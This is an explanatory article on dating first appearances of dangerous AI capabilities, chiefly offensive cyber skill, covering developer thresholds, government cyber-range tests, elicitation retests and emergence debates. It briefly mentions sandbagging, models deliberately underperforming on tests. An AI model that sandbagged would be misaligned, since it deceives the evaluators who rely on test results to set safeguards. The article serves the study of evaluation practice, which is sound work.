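# How reliable are public claims that a dangerous AI capability first appeared

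## What it means to say a dangerous capability has first appeared

A first-appearance claim is a public statement that an artificial intelligence (AI) system has shown a dangerous capability for the first time. Most such claims concern general-purpose models, which learn from very large amounts of text and other data and can then answer questions, write software and, when connected to the right tools, carry out long tasks on their own. The dangerous capabilities include breaking into computer networks, helping people make biological or chemical weapons, and acting outside human control. The claims come from companies that build the models, government institutes that test them, and security firms and academics.

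The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, made one such claim in 2026. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that this model, built by the American company Anthropic, was the first to take over a particular simulated company network from start to finish. That finding is much narrower than the claim that AI can now take over company networks.

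### The parts of a claim

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, defines capabilities as the tasks or functions that a person or an AI system can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". Under this definition, a model that would write a working computer virus on request has that capability even if no one ever asks. If the model can do it only with expert help and a large computing budget, it has the capability only under those conditions.

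A complete claim therefore specifies a system, a task, a success rate, the conditions, a baseline and a date. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) includes most of these in its scheme for describing tests, which is based on existing practice. AISI's result shows why each element matters.

The system itself can be ambiguous, because the product name "Claude Mythos Preview" has referred to several versions of the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which sets out the model's test results, distinguishes snapshots from different points in training, and also a "helpful only" version without safeguards. The differences can be large. The first snapshot AISI tested took over the simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later snapshot did so in 6 of 10, and also completed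 a second simulated network that the earlier snapshot had failed to complete.

The task was a cyber range, a simulated computer network used to test whether a model can carry out a whole attack. This one, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete them. The first snapshot completed 22 steps on average. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, which is so few attempts that, by the standard exact calculation, the result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

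A capability claim also depends on the test conditions. AISI's testers told the model to attack, gave it access to the network, and allowed it up to 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text that models read and write) per attempt. Nobody was defending the network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that the model was "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it network access, and declined to say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

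Some of these conditions concern elicitation, the effort testers put into getting a system's best performance. One developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), lists prompt engineering, fine-tuning (further training for a specific purpose) and tool use as ways to "avoid underestimating model capabilities". The reviewers gave the developer half marks on this point because it had named the right techniques but hadn't shown that its testers would try as hard as an attacker.

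A baseline is the standard of comparison, such as people without AI, people with a search engine, experts, or earlier models. AISI used two baselines, the next best model (Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which averaged 16 steps) and the 20-hour estimate for humans. When people do the task with a model's help, the relevant measure is uplift, or how much better they do with the AI system than with the baseline tools. A capable model may provide little uplift. For example, it may describe a dangerous procedure flawlessly but offer almost no uplift over a library, if the library has the same information and the hard part is the laboratory work.

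AISI also gives an example of a carefully worded claim. It estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, in AISI's own set-up and with 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in AISI's test suite. The claim includes the system, success rate, conditions, task and human baseline, but not the date.

### Five dates for one capability

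*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited academic papers that test language models in fields such as medicine, law and coding. Of the papers accessible in full, only 18.4% stated when the test took place. Readers then use whatever date is available, usually the publication date. At least five dates could count as the date a capability first appeared, and they can be far apart. For example, suppose a company trains a model that can write a working attack on a common make of office router.

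| Invented date | What happens | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 February 2025 | Training ends. The model could write the attack, but nobody asks for it. | When could a model first do it? |
| 12 May 2025 | The company opens the model to the public. | When could outsiders use the model? |
| 20 September 2025 | A university team sets the task for the first time, and the model succeeds. | When did someone first test for it? |
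| 15 January 2026 | The team publishes, and newspapers report that AI can "now" attack routers. | When did someone announce the result? |
| 8 June 2026 | A criminal gang uses the model to break into a firm. | When did someone first use it to do harm? |

All five dates are accurate, and the earliest and latest are sixteen months apart. Someone who read the January headlines would think the capability was new, although it was eleven months old and anyone with an account had been able to use it since May.

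The order varies from case to case. With Mythos Preview, testing and announcement came before public access. Anthropic saw early signs during training that the model would be very strong, and opened a first version to its own staff on 24 February 2026. Its testing showed that the model could find and exploit zero-days, software flaws unknown to those who could fix them, in major operating systems and web browsers. It announced this on 7 April, six weeks after internal use began, and gave access only to selected partners for defensive work. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that the general public got its first model of the same class, Fable 5, on 9 June. Outsiders' first access could therefore be dated to April, for the partners, or to June, for everyone else, though the June date is for a differently named model.

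OpenAI also had a gap of this kind, with GPT-4 available internally for six months before its release, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025). Outsiders rarely learn of such gaps while they last. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes the difficulty as circular, because regulators need information about a company's internal systems to oversee them, but only oversight could compel the company to provide that information.

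### Why the first observation sets only a latest possible date

Of the five dates, people usually want the one when a model first had the capability, but nobody observes that date directly. A test that succeeds on 20 September proves that the capability existed that day. The same model, or an older one, might also have succeeded in August or the previous winter. If *T* is the true date of first appearance and *t* is the date of the first genuine success, we can conclude only that *T* ≤ *t*.

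Setting an earliest possible date for a capability requires evidence that earlier models lacked it. Failed tests are only weak evidence of this, partly because a capable model can fail every attempt by chance. Claude Opus 4.6 attempted The Last Ones ten times and never finished. If its true success rate were one in ten, it would still fail all ten attempts about 35% of the time (0.9^10, treating the attempts as independent). It completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps, which makes a one-in-ten success rate less likely, but ten attempts cannot rule it out.

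A model can also fail for reasons largely unrelated to the ability being tested. AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on operational technology, the systems that run industrial machinery. The first snapshot of Mythos Preview did not complete it because it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. Testers may also cut attempts too short. When AISI measures trends, it caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens to keep models comparable, and it acknowledges that this understates what they can do. In experiments, some models have also performed below their ability when tested, which researchers call sandbagging.

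The worst behaviour testers find is a lower bound on the worst a model could do, and current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. The *Singapore Consensus*, an agreed list of research priorities for AI safety, takes this general position (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026).

Whether a model "could" do a task depends on the tools it had. Suppose a model finished training in February but first succeeded at a task in September, when somebody wrote new supporting software for it. Under the definition, the model could do the task with the tools available in September but not with those available in February, so the claim should name the tools. For some purposes, though, February remains the more important date, because anyone who already had the model in September needed only the software to gain the ability.

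### Overstatement and understatement

A claim overstates when it is false, when it is broader than its evidence, or when it calls something new that is not. An honest claim can be false because the test questions were in the model's training data, or because a badly built test let the model reach the answer by a shortcut. A claim becomes broader than its evidence when people repeat AISI's finding without mentioning that defenders were absent, or when a company states that it could not rule out a capability and others report that the model has it. "The first model to do this" often means "the first model we saw do this", and an earlier model may have been able to do the same thing if testers skipped it or tested it less hard.

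Understatement means either that the capability existed earlier than the claim implies or that someone declared it absent when it was present. *Frontier Lag* suggests how easily the second can happen. Gringras and Salahshoor scored the models in 12,668 papers on an index that combines many tests into one number, and compared each with the best model publicly available at the time of the test. The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind, about a third more than the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which are a full version and a tier apart. Yet by the audit's estimate, 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. If such a paper reports that "AI cannot" do something, it has shown only that an older or cheaper model did not do it.

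The size of the lag is less certain than its direction. Most papers give no test date, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate it. Among the 746 scored papers that did state one, the median gap was only 3.52 points. They also reran none of the studies, so nobody knows how many of the negative findings a better model would have overturned. Their audit covers professional and academic tasks, and they did not set out to measure research on weapons or cyberattacks.

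One sentence can make both errors, and they do not cancel out. The claim "AI can now take over company networks", printed in April 2026, would have been too broad, because nobody had defended the network. The word "now" would also have been late, because Anthropic's staff had been using a version of the model since February. If only the breadth were corrected, readers would rightly think the danger smaller than the headline suggested, but they would still wrongly think it was new in April.

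### Who relies on the dates

Forecasters use the dates to draw trends. The best-known chart comes from METR, a research non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete by how long a human would need for them. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* (Fox) explains that the chart places each model at its release date. If every company waited equally long before releasing, this would shift the whole line without changing its slope, but delays vary, and progress is fast enough for them to matter. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its estimate of 8 months the previous November. At the faster rate, a six-month delay like GPT-4's hides about a 2.4-fold increase in task length. Developers rely on the dates because many have committed to capability thresholds, which are levels of ability,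 written down in advance, that trigger extra safeguards once a model reaches them. If a company notices late that a model has reached a threshold, the safeguards come late too. Legislators face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma", in which early rules may prove useless or harmful and waiting for proof may leave people exposed. Some have begun to ask about models still inside the companies. California's SB 53 requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks them to describe how a model has been used. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither specifies what developers should disclose about internal use. A developer can therefore comply with both without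 making clear when a capability arose.

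## Tests against fixed thresholds by developers and government institutes

Developers write capability thresholds in advance so that nobody has to argue about what counts as dangerous after seeing the results. A company first describes a dangerous ability in words. Its staff then choose tasks to represent that ability, because some abilities, such as attacking critical systems, can't be tested safely on real targets. They run one snapshot of a model on the tasks, and somebody judges whether the results show the ability described. If they do, the day of the run is the latest date the capability could have first appeared, and an earlier model's genuine failure on the same tasks sets the earliest.

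The testing timetable also affects the date on which a capability is reported. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), staff fully assess a new frontier model before outsiders first get access to it. They repeat the assessment for later versions only if the model's abilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier case that its risks were acceptable. Google also sets "alert thresholds", which a model should reach before it reaches the real threshold. If a model reaches an alert threshold and Google still thinks it is far from the real one, the company may move the alert threshold. A report that a model has reached an alert threshold therefore gives the date of a warning, and the capability itself may be some way off.

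### What the cyber thresholds require

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the wording about cyber capabilities in documents from OpenAI, Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) and Anthropic. It uses slightly older editions of the Google and Anthropic documents, but the newer ones, of April and July 2026, do not change the comparison. OpenAI repeated its highest threshold almost unchanged in August and September.

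| Developer and level | What a model must be able to do | Baseline named |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Remove "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | None |
| OpenAI, Critical | Find and exploit zero-days of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone | None |
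| Google, Cyber uplift level 1 | Give enough uplift with "high impact cyber attacks" to add expected harm "at severe scale" | A world without generative AI |
| Anthropic | No cyber threshold | None |

Only Google names a baseline for measuring uplift, in a footnote. The result can depend on that choice. If criminals already have a free model that writes good attack code, a new model that is equally good provides a great deal of uplift compared with a world without generative AI, but none compared with what they already had. OpenAI's High level refers to "existing" bottlenecks without giving a year, so it is unclear whether a model can count as removing a bottleneck that its predecessor already removed.

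Companies also define their thresholds differently. Anterola and colleagues class OpenAI's as capability-based, because they depend on what the model can do, and Google's as outcome-based, because they depend on how much harm would follow. A model could therefore reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google's threshold, and the two companies could honestly report different dates for when the same capability first appeared.

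Anthropic had the most publicised cyber result of spring 2026, but it has no cyber threshold. An earlier edition of its policy described the worrying abilities but said the exact threshold was "not clear at present", and the February 2026 rewrite dropped the category. Anthropic still runs cyber tests, but it has not set a threshold, so there is no date on which Mythos Preview crossed one. The company is more precise about the baseline for novel chemical and biological weapons. A footnote to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) suggests comparing the help a model gives with what is available in a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

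Words such as "many", "hardened" and "severe" leave much to judgement. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the association of leading developers, points out that a clear line is hard to draw because security changes continually as people discover new flaws and patch old ones. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot specify in detail beforehand which tests will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. The definitions also change, so a statement that a model has or has not reached a threshold means little unless the reader knows which version was used. Anthropic changed its definition of automated AI research in April and again in July 2026, and its definition of novel weapons production in May.

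### Determinations made as a precaution

A precautionary determination is a developer's decision to treat a threshold as reached because tests could not rule it out. Such decisions follow from where a company puts the burden of proof. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced tests specified in advance with a requirement to show that each model was far enough from the thresholds. An earlier edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed a model to keep the ordinary safeguards only if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. If tests can no longer show this, the model gets the stronger safeguards by default.

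Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was the first Anthropic model to get the company's ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic said it had not determined whether the model had passed the relevant threshold, which concerned helping people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. But it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for every earlier model. Two months later OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI treated it as High in biology, which it defined as the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence the system could do this.

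Neither company had found that AI can now help novices make biological weapons, though either announcement could easily be misreported as saying so, with a date of May or July 2025. Unlike a successful test, a precautionary determination does not show that the capability existed by that date. The capability may have appeared earlier or may appear later, and the model in question may never have had it. The date marks when the developer no longer had enough evidence that the model was safe, which can happen because the model improved or only because the tests were too easy.

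The reliability of these claims also depends on how much risk the developer tolerates. Suppose a company adds safeguards whenever it sees at least a one-in-ten chance that a model has crossed a threshold. If its estimates are sound and mostly close to one in ten, roughly nine in ten of the models that get safeguards will not have crossed the threshold. Anyone who recorded each decision to add safeguards as a first appearance would therefore be wrong most of the time, though the policy itself may be excellent, since unnecessary safeguards do far less harm than a catastrophe.

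On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after several days of internal tests, it could not rule out that its model Astra had Critical cyber capability. The company tightened security around the model and paused internal work that did not meet the new requirements. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed Astra met the Critical threshold, the first model it had placed at that level.

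OpenAI had gathered better evidence in between. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. Solutions to those flaws might have been in the training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra far outperformed the older GPT-5.6 Sol on this test and used two zero-days that were not part of it. Experts also watched Astra break out of a hardened browser and take full control of a hardened operating system.

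That is a real first-appearance claim, and a forecaster should give it much more weight than the August notice. It still required judgement, because the first way to reach Critical requires zero-days in "many" hardened critical systems, and the evidence OpenAI described came mostly from a browser, one of its components and an operating system.

In September 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 treated the model as having reached the lower of two biology thresholds, which concerns helping people with basic training produce known kinds of weapons. In November, the company judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. To cross it, a model must be able to stand in for one of a small number of world-leading specialists (Anthropic suggests hundreds), so that a well-funded team could develop a novel weapon with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. No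 company can test that directly, because it would have to hire such a team and let it try. Anthropic instead inferred its verdict from safer tasks, so how well the verdict shows that the capability had not yet appeared depends on how closely those tasks represent the real work. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews new models at length, agreed with the verdict in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would detect a sudden jump in capability in advance.

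Developers qualify some of their negative findings. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research. In the same notice it said that confidently ruling this out was "increasingly difficult" and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

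### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's cyber ranges avoid some of these difficulties because a model either takes over the network or does not. The Last Ones is the undefended 32-step company network described above, and Cooling Tower is the industrial network where the first snapshot of Mythos Preview got stuck. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reported that the later snapshot, which Anthropic also gave to its partners, solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, matching the result that made news in April.

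| Range | Model | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first snapshot | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later snapshot | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, first snapshot | None |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, later snapshot | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol (control model) | None |
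| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

How much does 3 of 10 against 0 of 10 prove? Suppose the first snapshot of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 were equally able, and that between them they solved the range three times in twenty runs. The chance that all three solves would fall to Mythos Preview is

C(10,3) / C(20,3) = 120 / 1,140 ≈ 0.11,

where C(*n*,*k*) is the number of ways of choosing *k* runs from *n*. This is the one-sided p-value from Fisher's exact test, the usual way of comparing two small sets of successes and failures. Researchers commonly ask for a value below 0.05, so on complete solves alone the April result was suggestive and no more.

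The gap in average steps, 22 for Mythos Preview against 16 for Opus 4.6, matters because every run contributes to it. But most of the gap comes from the same three complete runs, so it is only partly independent evidence. Mythos Preview's ten runs total about 220 steps, and the three complete runs account for 96 of them. The other seven averaged roughly 18 steps, only a little more than Opus 4.6's average.

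What settled the matter was more testing. The later snapshot's 6 of 10 against Opus 4.6's 0 of 10 gives a p-value of about 0.005. (Against the first snapshot's 3 of 10 it gives only 0.18, so the improvement between the two snapshots is much less certain than the lead over Opus 4.6.)

The failures of older models need the same scrutiny, because a claim that a newer model was first depends on them. Opus 4.6's ten failures are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to about 26% (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05). AISI gave three older models, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 Codex, only five runs each at the full budget of 100 million tokens, and five failures are compatible with a true rate of up to 45%. It stopped GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 at 10 million tokens. All these models averaged fewer steps than Opus 4.6, which makes success rates near these upper limits unlikely.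 Even so, one of them might have finished the range with more attempts or a larger computing budget.

### One success in many attempts

Testers can make the same model look weak or strong by choosing how to count. Pass@k is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

A model that succeeds on 5% of attempts scores 56% on pass@16, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, because 1 − 0.95^16 ≈ 0.56. The 56% figure is the relevant one for an attacker who can keep trying without consequence, but 5% is closer to the attacker's real chance of success if the first failure would alert the defenders. It is a mistake to compare one model's pass@16 with another model's average success rate.

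*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, reports both an average success rate and the share of tasks solved at least once. On a suite of complete attack scenarios, the average success rate rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. On a suite of smaller tasks, GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 (91%) at least once. The 59% and 91% are not directly comparable, and the 91% does not show whether the model solves the smaller tasks reliably. A model with a one-in-five chance of success on each attempt would be expected to solve about 89% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts.

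Irregular's third suite, which uses real software and hardware, shows another problem with inferring a capability from a test. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the challenges labelled Easy, 15% of the Medium ones and 17% of the Hard ones, while GPT-6 Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39%. Neither solved an Elite challenge. Scores should fall from one level to the next if the labels measure difficulty for a model, but they mostly do not. A claim that an AI was the first to solve "hard" hacking problems would therefore depend on labels that poorly reflect difficulty for these models.

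### Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two OpenAI models had beaten its hardest range to date. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the range tests whether a model can find its own way into a company network that experts have reviewed for security and that has no deliberately planted route in. This was a different sort of problem from The Last Ones, which was small and weakly defended.

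*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a test range that AISI built with the American security company SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped to review the design. The range simulates a company doing sensitive research, with separate systems of accounts and permissions for the corporate, management and research parts. Its protections include a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic and software that monitors individual machines for attacks. A model starts on a computer attached to the network, without a password for any company account. Its goal is to recover the scrambled form of the chief administrator's password in the research part, which would give it control of the Windows machines there. AISI told the models the goal but not how to reach it. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and wrote or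 repaired their own tools, behaviour that AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

GPT-6.2 Astra solved all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra solved 11, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reported that an unrelated infrastructure fault had stopped the twelfth. Counting that run as a failure would make no important difference. Twelve successes in 12 runs give 95% confidence that GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this range is at least 78%.

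GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, took the same test as a control to show that the result depends on the new model, and it failed every time. The April result had no such control. Even if the control had made only three attempts, the chance of a split this clean between two equally able models would be 1 in 455.

AISI discovered that a misconfigured router had let models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network. They could therefore reach protected internal services from the starting computer without first breaking into the outward-facing machines, an advantage AISI had not intended. If the fault alone had made the range easy, GPT-5.6 Sol, the control, should have solved it too, but it did not. The comparison between the models therefore still holds, though it is less certain that the successful models would have solved the range as AISI designed it.

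Zorz also reports that AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards off, so the results do not describe what an ordinary customer could get from them. The machines ran automated protection, but no human or AI defenders were responding to alarms. AISI had switched off one of Windows' stronger password protections because it worked badly in the simulation, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was also small, with no real users and no cloud services, whereas most organisations now depend on the cloud. However, AISI noted that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the models' results.

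Such conditions quickly disappear in press coverage. The headlines *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) and *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) both give a time that cannot have been typical. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

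The Zero Energy result is relevant to OpenAI's September claim about Astra because the second route to the Critical level is a novel, complete attack on a hardened target, given only a high-level goal. AISI, a government institute, has now observed something very similar on one undefended network. The result does not show that the capability first appeared in December, because GPT-6 Astra also solved the range and OpenAI had already placed it at the Critical level in September. It also does not show that OpenAI was the first company to reach the capability, because all three models tested were OpenAI's. AISI expects to test other companies' models later.

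### When a test stops separating models

A test is saturated when scores are so close to its practical maximum that it no longer separates models. AISI warned in April that cyber ranges without defences would soon be too easy to distinguish the best models or measure trends, and it began building harder ones. Its short hacking puzzles were also approaching saturation. No model could complete the expert-level puzzles before April 2025, but a year later Mythos Preview was solving 73% of them.

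A saturated test distorts dates in two ways. While it remains in use, it hides advances because a much better model scores about the same as its predecessor. When testers introduce a harder test and a new model solves it, readers will date the advance to the new test. The date of a first solve therefore depends partly on when AISI built the range. Shanklin reported that AISI had expected the Zero Energy range to hold "for a lot longer". The control model scored zero and the two newer models got full marks, so the range separated the two generations but could not measure any further improvement.

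Saturated tests also make trends harder to measure. The Decoder reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had both "substantially exceeded" the doubling rate that AISI estimated in February for cyber tasks. But both models had saturated the test suite, which made the estimates for them very uncertain, and it was unclear whether the trend had steepened or the models had made a single jump.

### Do dangerous abilities appear suddenly?

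In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of tasks, including arithmetic, on which small models scored no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. If dangerous abilities emerge this way, testing a current model gives little warning of what later models will be able to do.

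Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that sudden jumps in ability often result from the choice of metric. If an answer counts as correct only when every digit is right, a model's score can stay near zero for a long time while the model steadily improves at single digits. When they rescored the arithmetic of OpenAI's GPT-3 models with a metric that gives partial credit, most of the suddenness disappeared. With more test questions, they also detected some ability in small models that had seemed to have none. More than 92% of the emergent abilities they examined on a large public collection of tasks appeared under two metrics, neither of which gives partial credit.

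The same arithmetic applies to a cyber range. Suppose a model must complete 32 steps in a row, each with the same chance of success.

| Chance of passing each step | Chance of finishing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |

A modest improvement at each step takes the model from almost never finishing to finishing half the time. In real attacks, however, some steps are harder than others. If the steps of The Last Ones were equally hard, a model that averaged 16 of them, as Opus 4.6 did, should have finished about one run in five. It finished none of its ten runs, which could be bad luck (the chance is about 9%) but may mean that a few late steps are much harder than the rest. A model that learned to pass one of those steps would show a sudden jump under any metric.

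Later work partly challenges the 2023 reply. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues compared models by how well they predict text rather than by size. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until the models predicted text well enough, even under metrics that give partial credit. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues found that training small models further on a task makes the jump come earlier. In some cases, they could use its position to predict whether a model trained with up to four times the computing power would have the ability.

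The dispute matters for thresholds because developers test at intervals and need a safety margin between tests. Anthropic's first policy called for a margin large enough to cover a sixfold increase in scale. By October 2024 Anthropic had concluded that its techniques could not predict such a margin with confidence, but it judged the risk minimal for the time being because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument supports that judgement only if testers track a smooth measure, such as steps completed, as well as the final result. Even then, harm could arrive suddenly after years of steady growth in the underlying skill, because an attacker who completes 31 of 32 necessary steps still fails.

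## Repeat tests with more effort, and how far they move the date

A model's failure helps to date a capability only if the model would also have failed a better test. Testers often discover later that it could have passed. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's recorded performance and what it could do with better elicitation. When the gap is large, a capability seems to appear when somebody first tests for it properly, which may be months after a model first had it.

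Testers have seven main ways to get more out of a model. They can reword the prompt to state what counts as success or to ask the model to work through the problem before answering. They can give it tools, such as a debugger. They can write better supporting software to pass the model's commands to a computer, return the results and keep a record of what has been tried. They can train it further on similar tasks, or remove its refusals to help with anything harmful. They can also allow it more attempts, or more computing power on each attempt. Several of these methods cost almost nothing, yet well-known tests have left them out.

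### Google's retest of Meta's hacking benchmark

In April 2024 Meta published *CYBERSECEVAL 2*, a collection of security tests for language models. In two of the tests, a model was given the source code of a small faulty program and had to find an input that would exploit the fault. On a scale where 1 meant complete success, the best scores on the two tests were 0.05 and 0.24. Meta's researchers concluded that the models were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack or defence "in their present states".

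Two months later Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's vulnerability-hunting team Project Zero, reported scores of 1.00 and 0.76 for GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model that had scored 0.05 and 0.16 in Meta's tests. They first repeated Meta's procedure and got similarly low scores, so a change in the model does not explain the difference.

Meta's prompt asked for only the answer, so the model had to respond without reasoning first. It also could not test inputs. Google's system, Project Naptime, let the model reason at length, look up parts of the code, run scripts and watch the program in a debugger. Each attempt could take up to 16 steps, and software automatically checked whether it had worked.

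| GPT-4 Turbo's score | 1 attempt | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow, Meta's prompt | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Buffer overflow, Naptime | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Memory corruption, Meta's prompt with better crash detection | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| Memory corruption, Naptime | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| Memory corruption, Naptime, shortcut removed | 0.32 | 0.55 |

In the buffer overflow test, the model had to make a program write past the end of a block of memory. Tools and room to reason accounted for most of the improvement, since a single attempt with Naptime did much better than twenty with Meta's prompt. In the memory corruption test, the tools barely improved the first attempt but made repeated attempts far more successful. Part of the improvement on that test came from software that Glazunov and Brand added to detect memory errors more reliably. It doubled GPT-4 Turbo's single-attempt score from 0.16 to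 0.32 under Meta's own prompt, before the model had any new help.

The wording of the prompt also affected scores. Meta's prompt for the buffer overflow test did not say that the model had to exploit a flaw. When Glazunov and Brand added one sentence saying so, the score of a smaller Google model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72 over twenty attempts.

The retest also overstated the result, because some of the memory corruption programs contained an easy way to crash them that Meta had not intended. GPT-4 Turbo's score fell from 0.76 to 0.55 once Google's team removed it. Glazunov and Brand also pointed out that these puzzles always contain a flaw, whereas much of real security research is finding the right place to look. (The same caution applies to later tests that gave small models the bugs Mythos Preview had found.) They thought models still needed substantial progress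 before they would affect security researchers' daily work. Meta's scores were far too low, but the retest did not refute Meta's judgement about practical effects in 2024.

### Palisade's retest of InterCode-CTF

InterCode-CTF is a set of 100 hacking puzzles from a practice site for high-school students, each solved by finding a hidden piece of text called a flag. The benchmark's creators reported in 2023 that GPT-4 solved 40 of the puzzles. In March 2024 Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 1.0 had solved 24 of the 81 it attempted, or 29%. Another team reached 72 of 100 that September and credited its specially designed interactive tools. In December, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues at Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, reported solving 81 of 85, or 95%, with well-known methods and no interactive tools (*Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, 2024).

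Palisade left out 15 puzzles, mostly because they depended on internet resources that were no longer available. If all 15 counted as failures, the score would still be 81 of 100. A more serious problem with comparing 95% and 29% is that the scores come from different models. Palisade tested only OpenAI models, so 29% may have been a fair score for Gemini 1.0.

The results for OpenAI's GPT-4o make a better comparison, because Palisade ran that model under both designs.

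| Set-up for GPT-4o | Puzzles solved, of 85 |
|---|---|
| Original design, 1 attempt | 26 |
| Original design, 10 attempts | 43 |
| Palisade's design, 5 attempts | 79 |

(The 81 in the headline result came from letting a stronger model, o1-preview, do the planning.)

The original design gave the model ten turns and cut each result it saw to 500 characters. Turtayev and colleagues at Palisade noticed that the model often found the flag but ran out of turns before it could submit it, so puzzles it had in effect solved were counted as failures. They raised the limit to 30 turns and showed the model its full history. They also installed the programs it had been trying to use, turned on a feature that kept its commands in a valid format, and had it write down its reasoning before each action and make a plan partway through.

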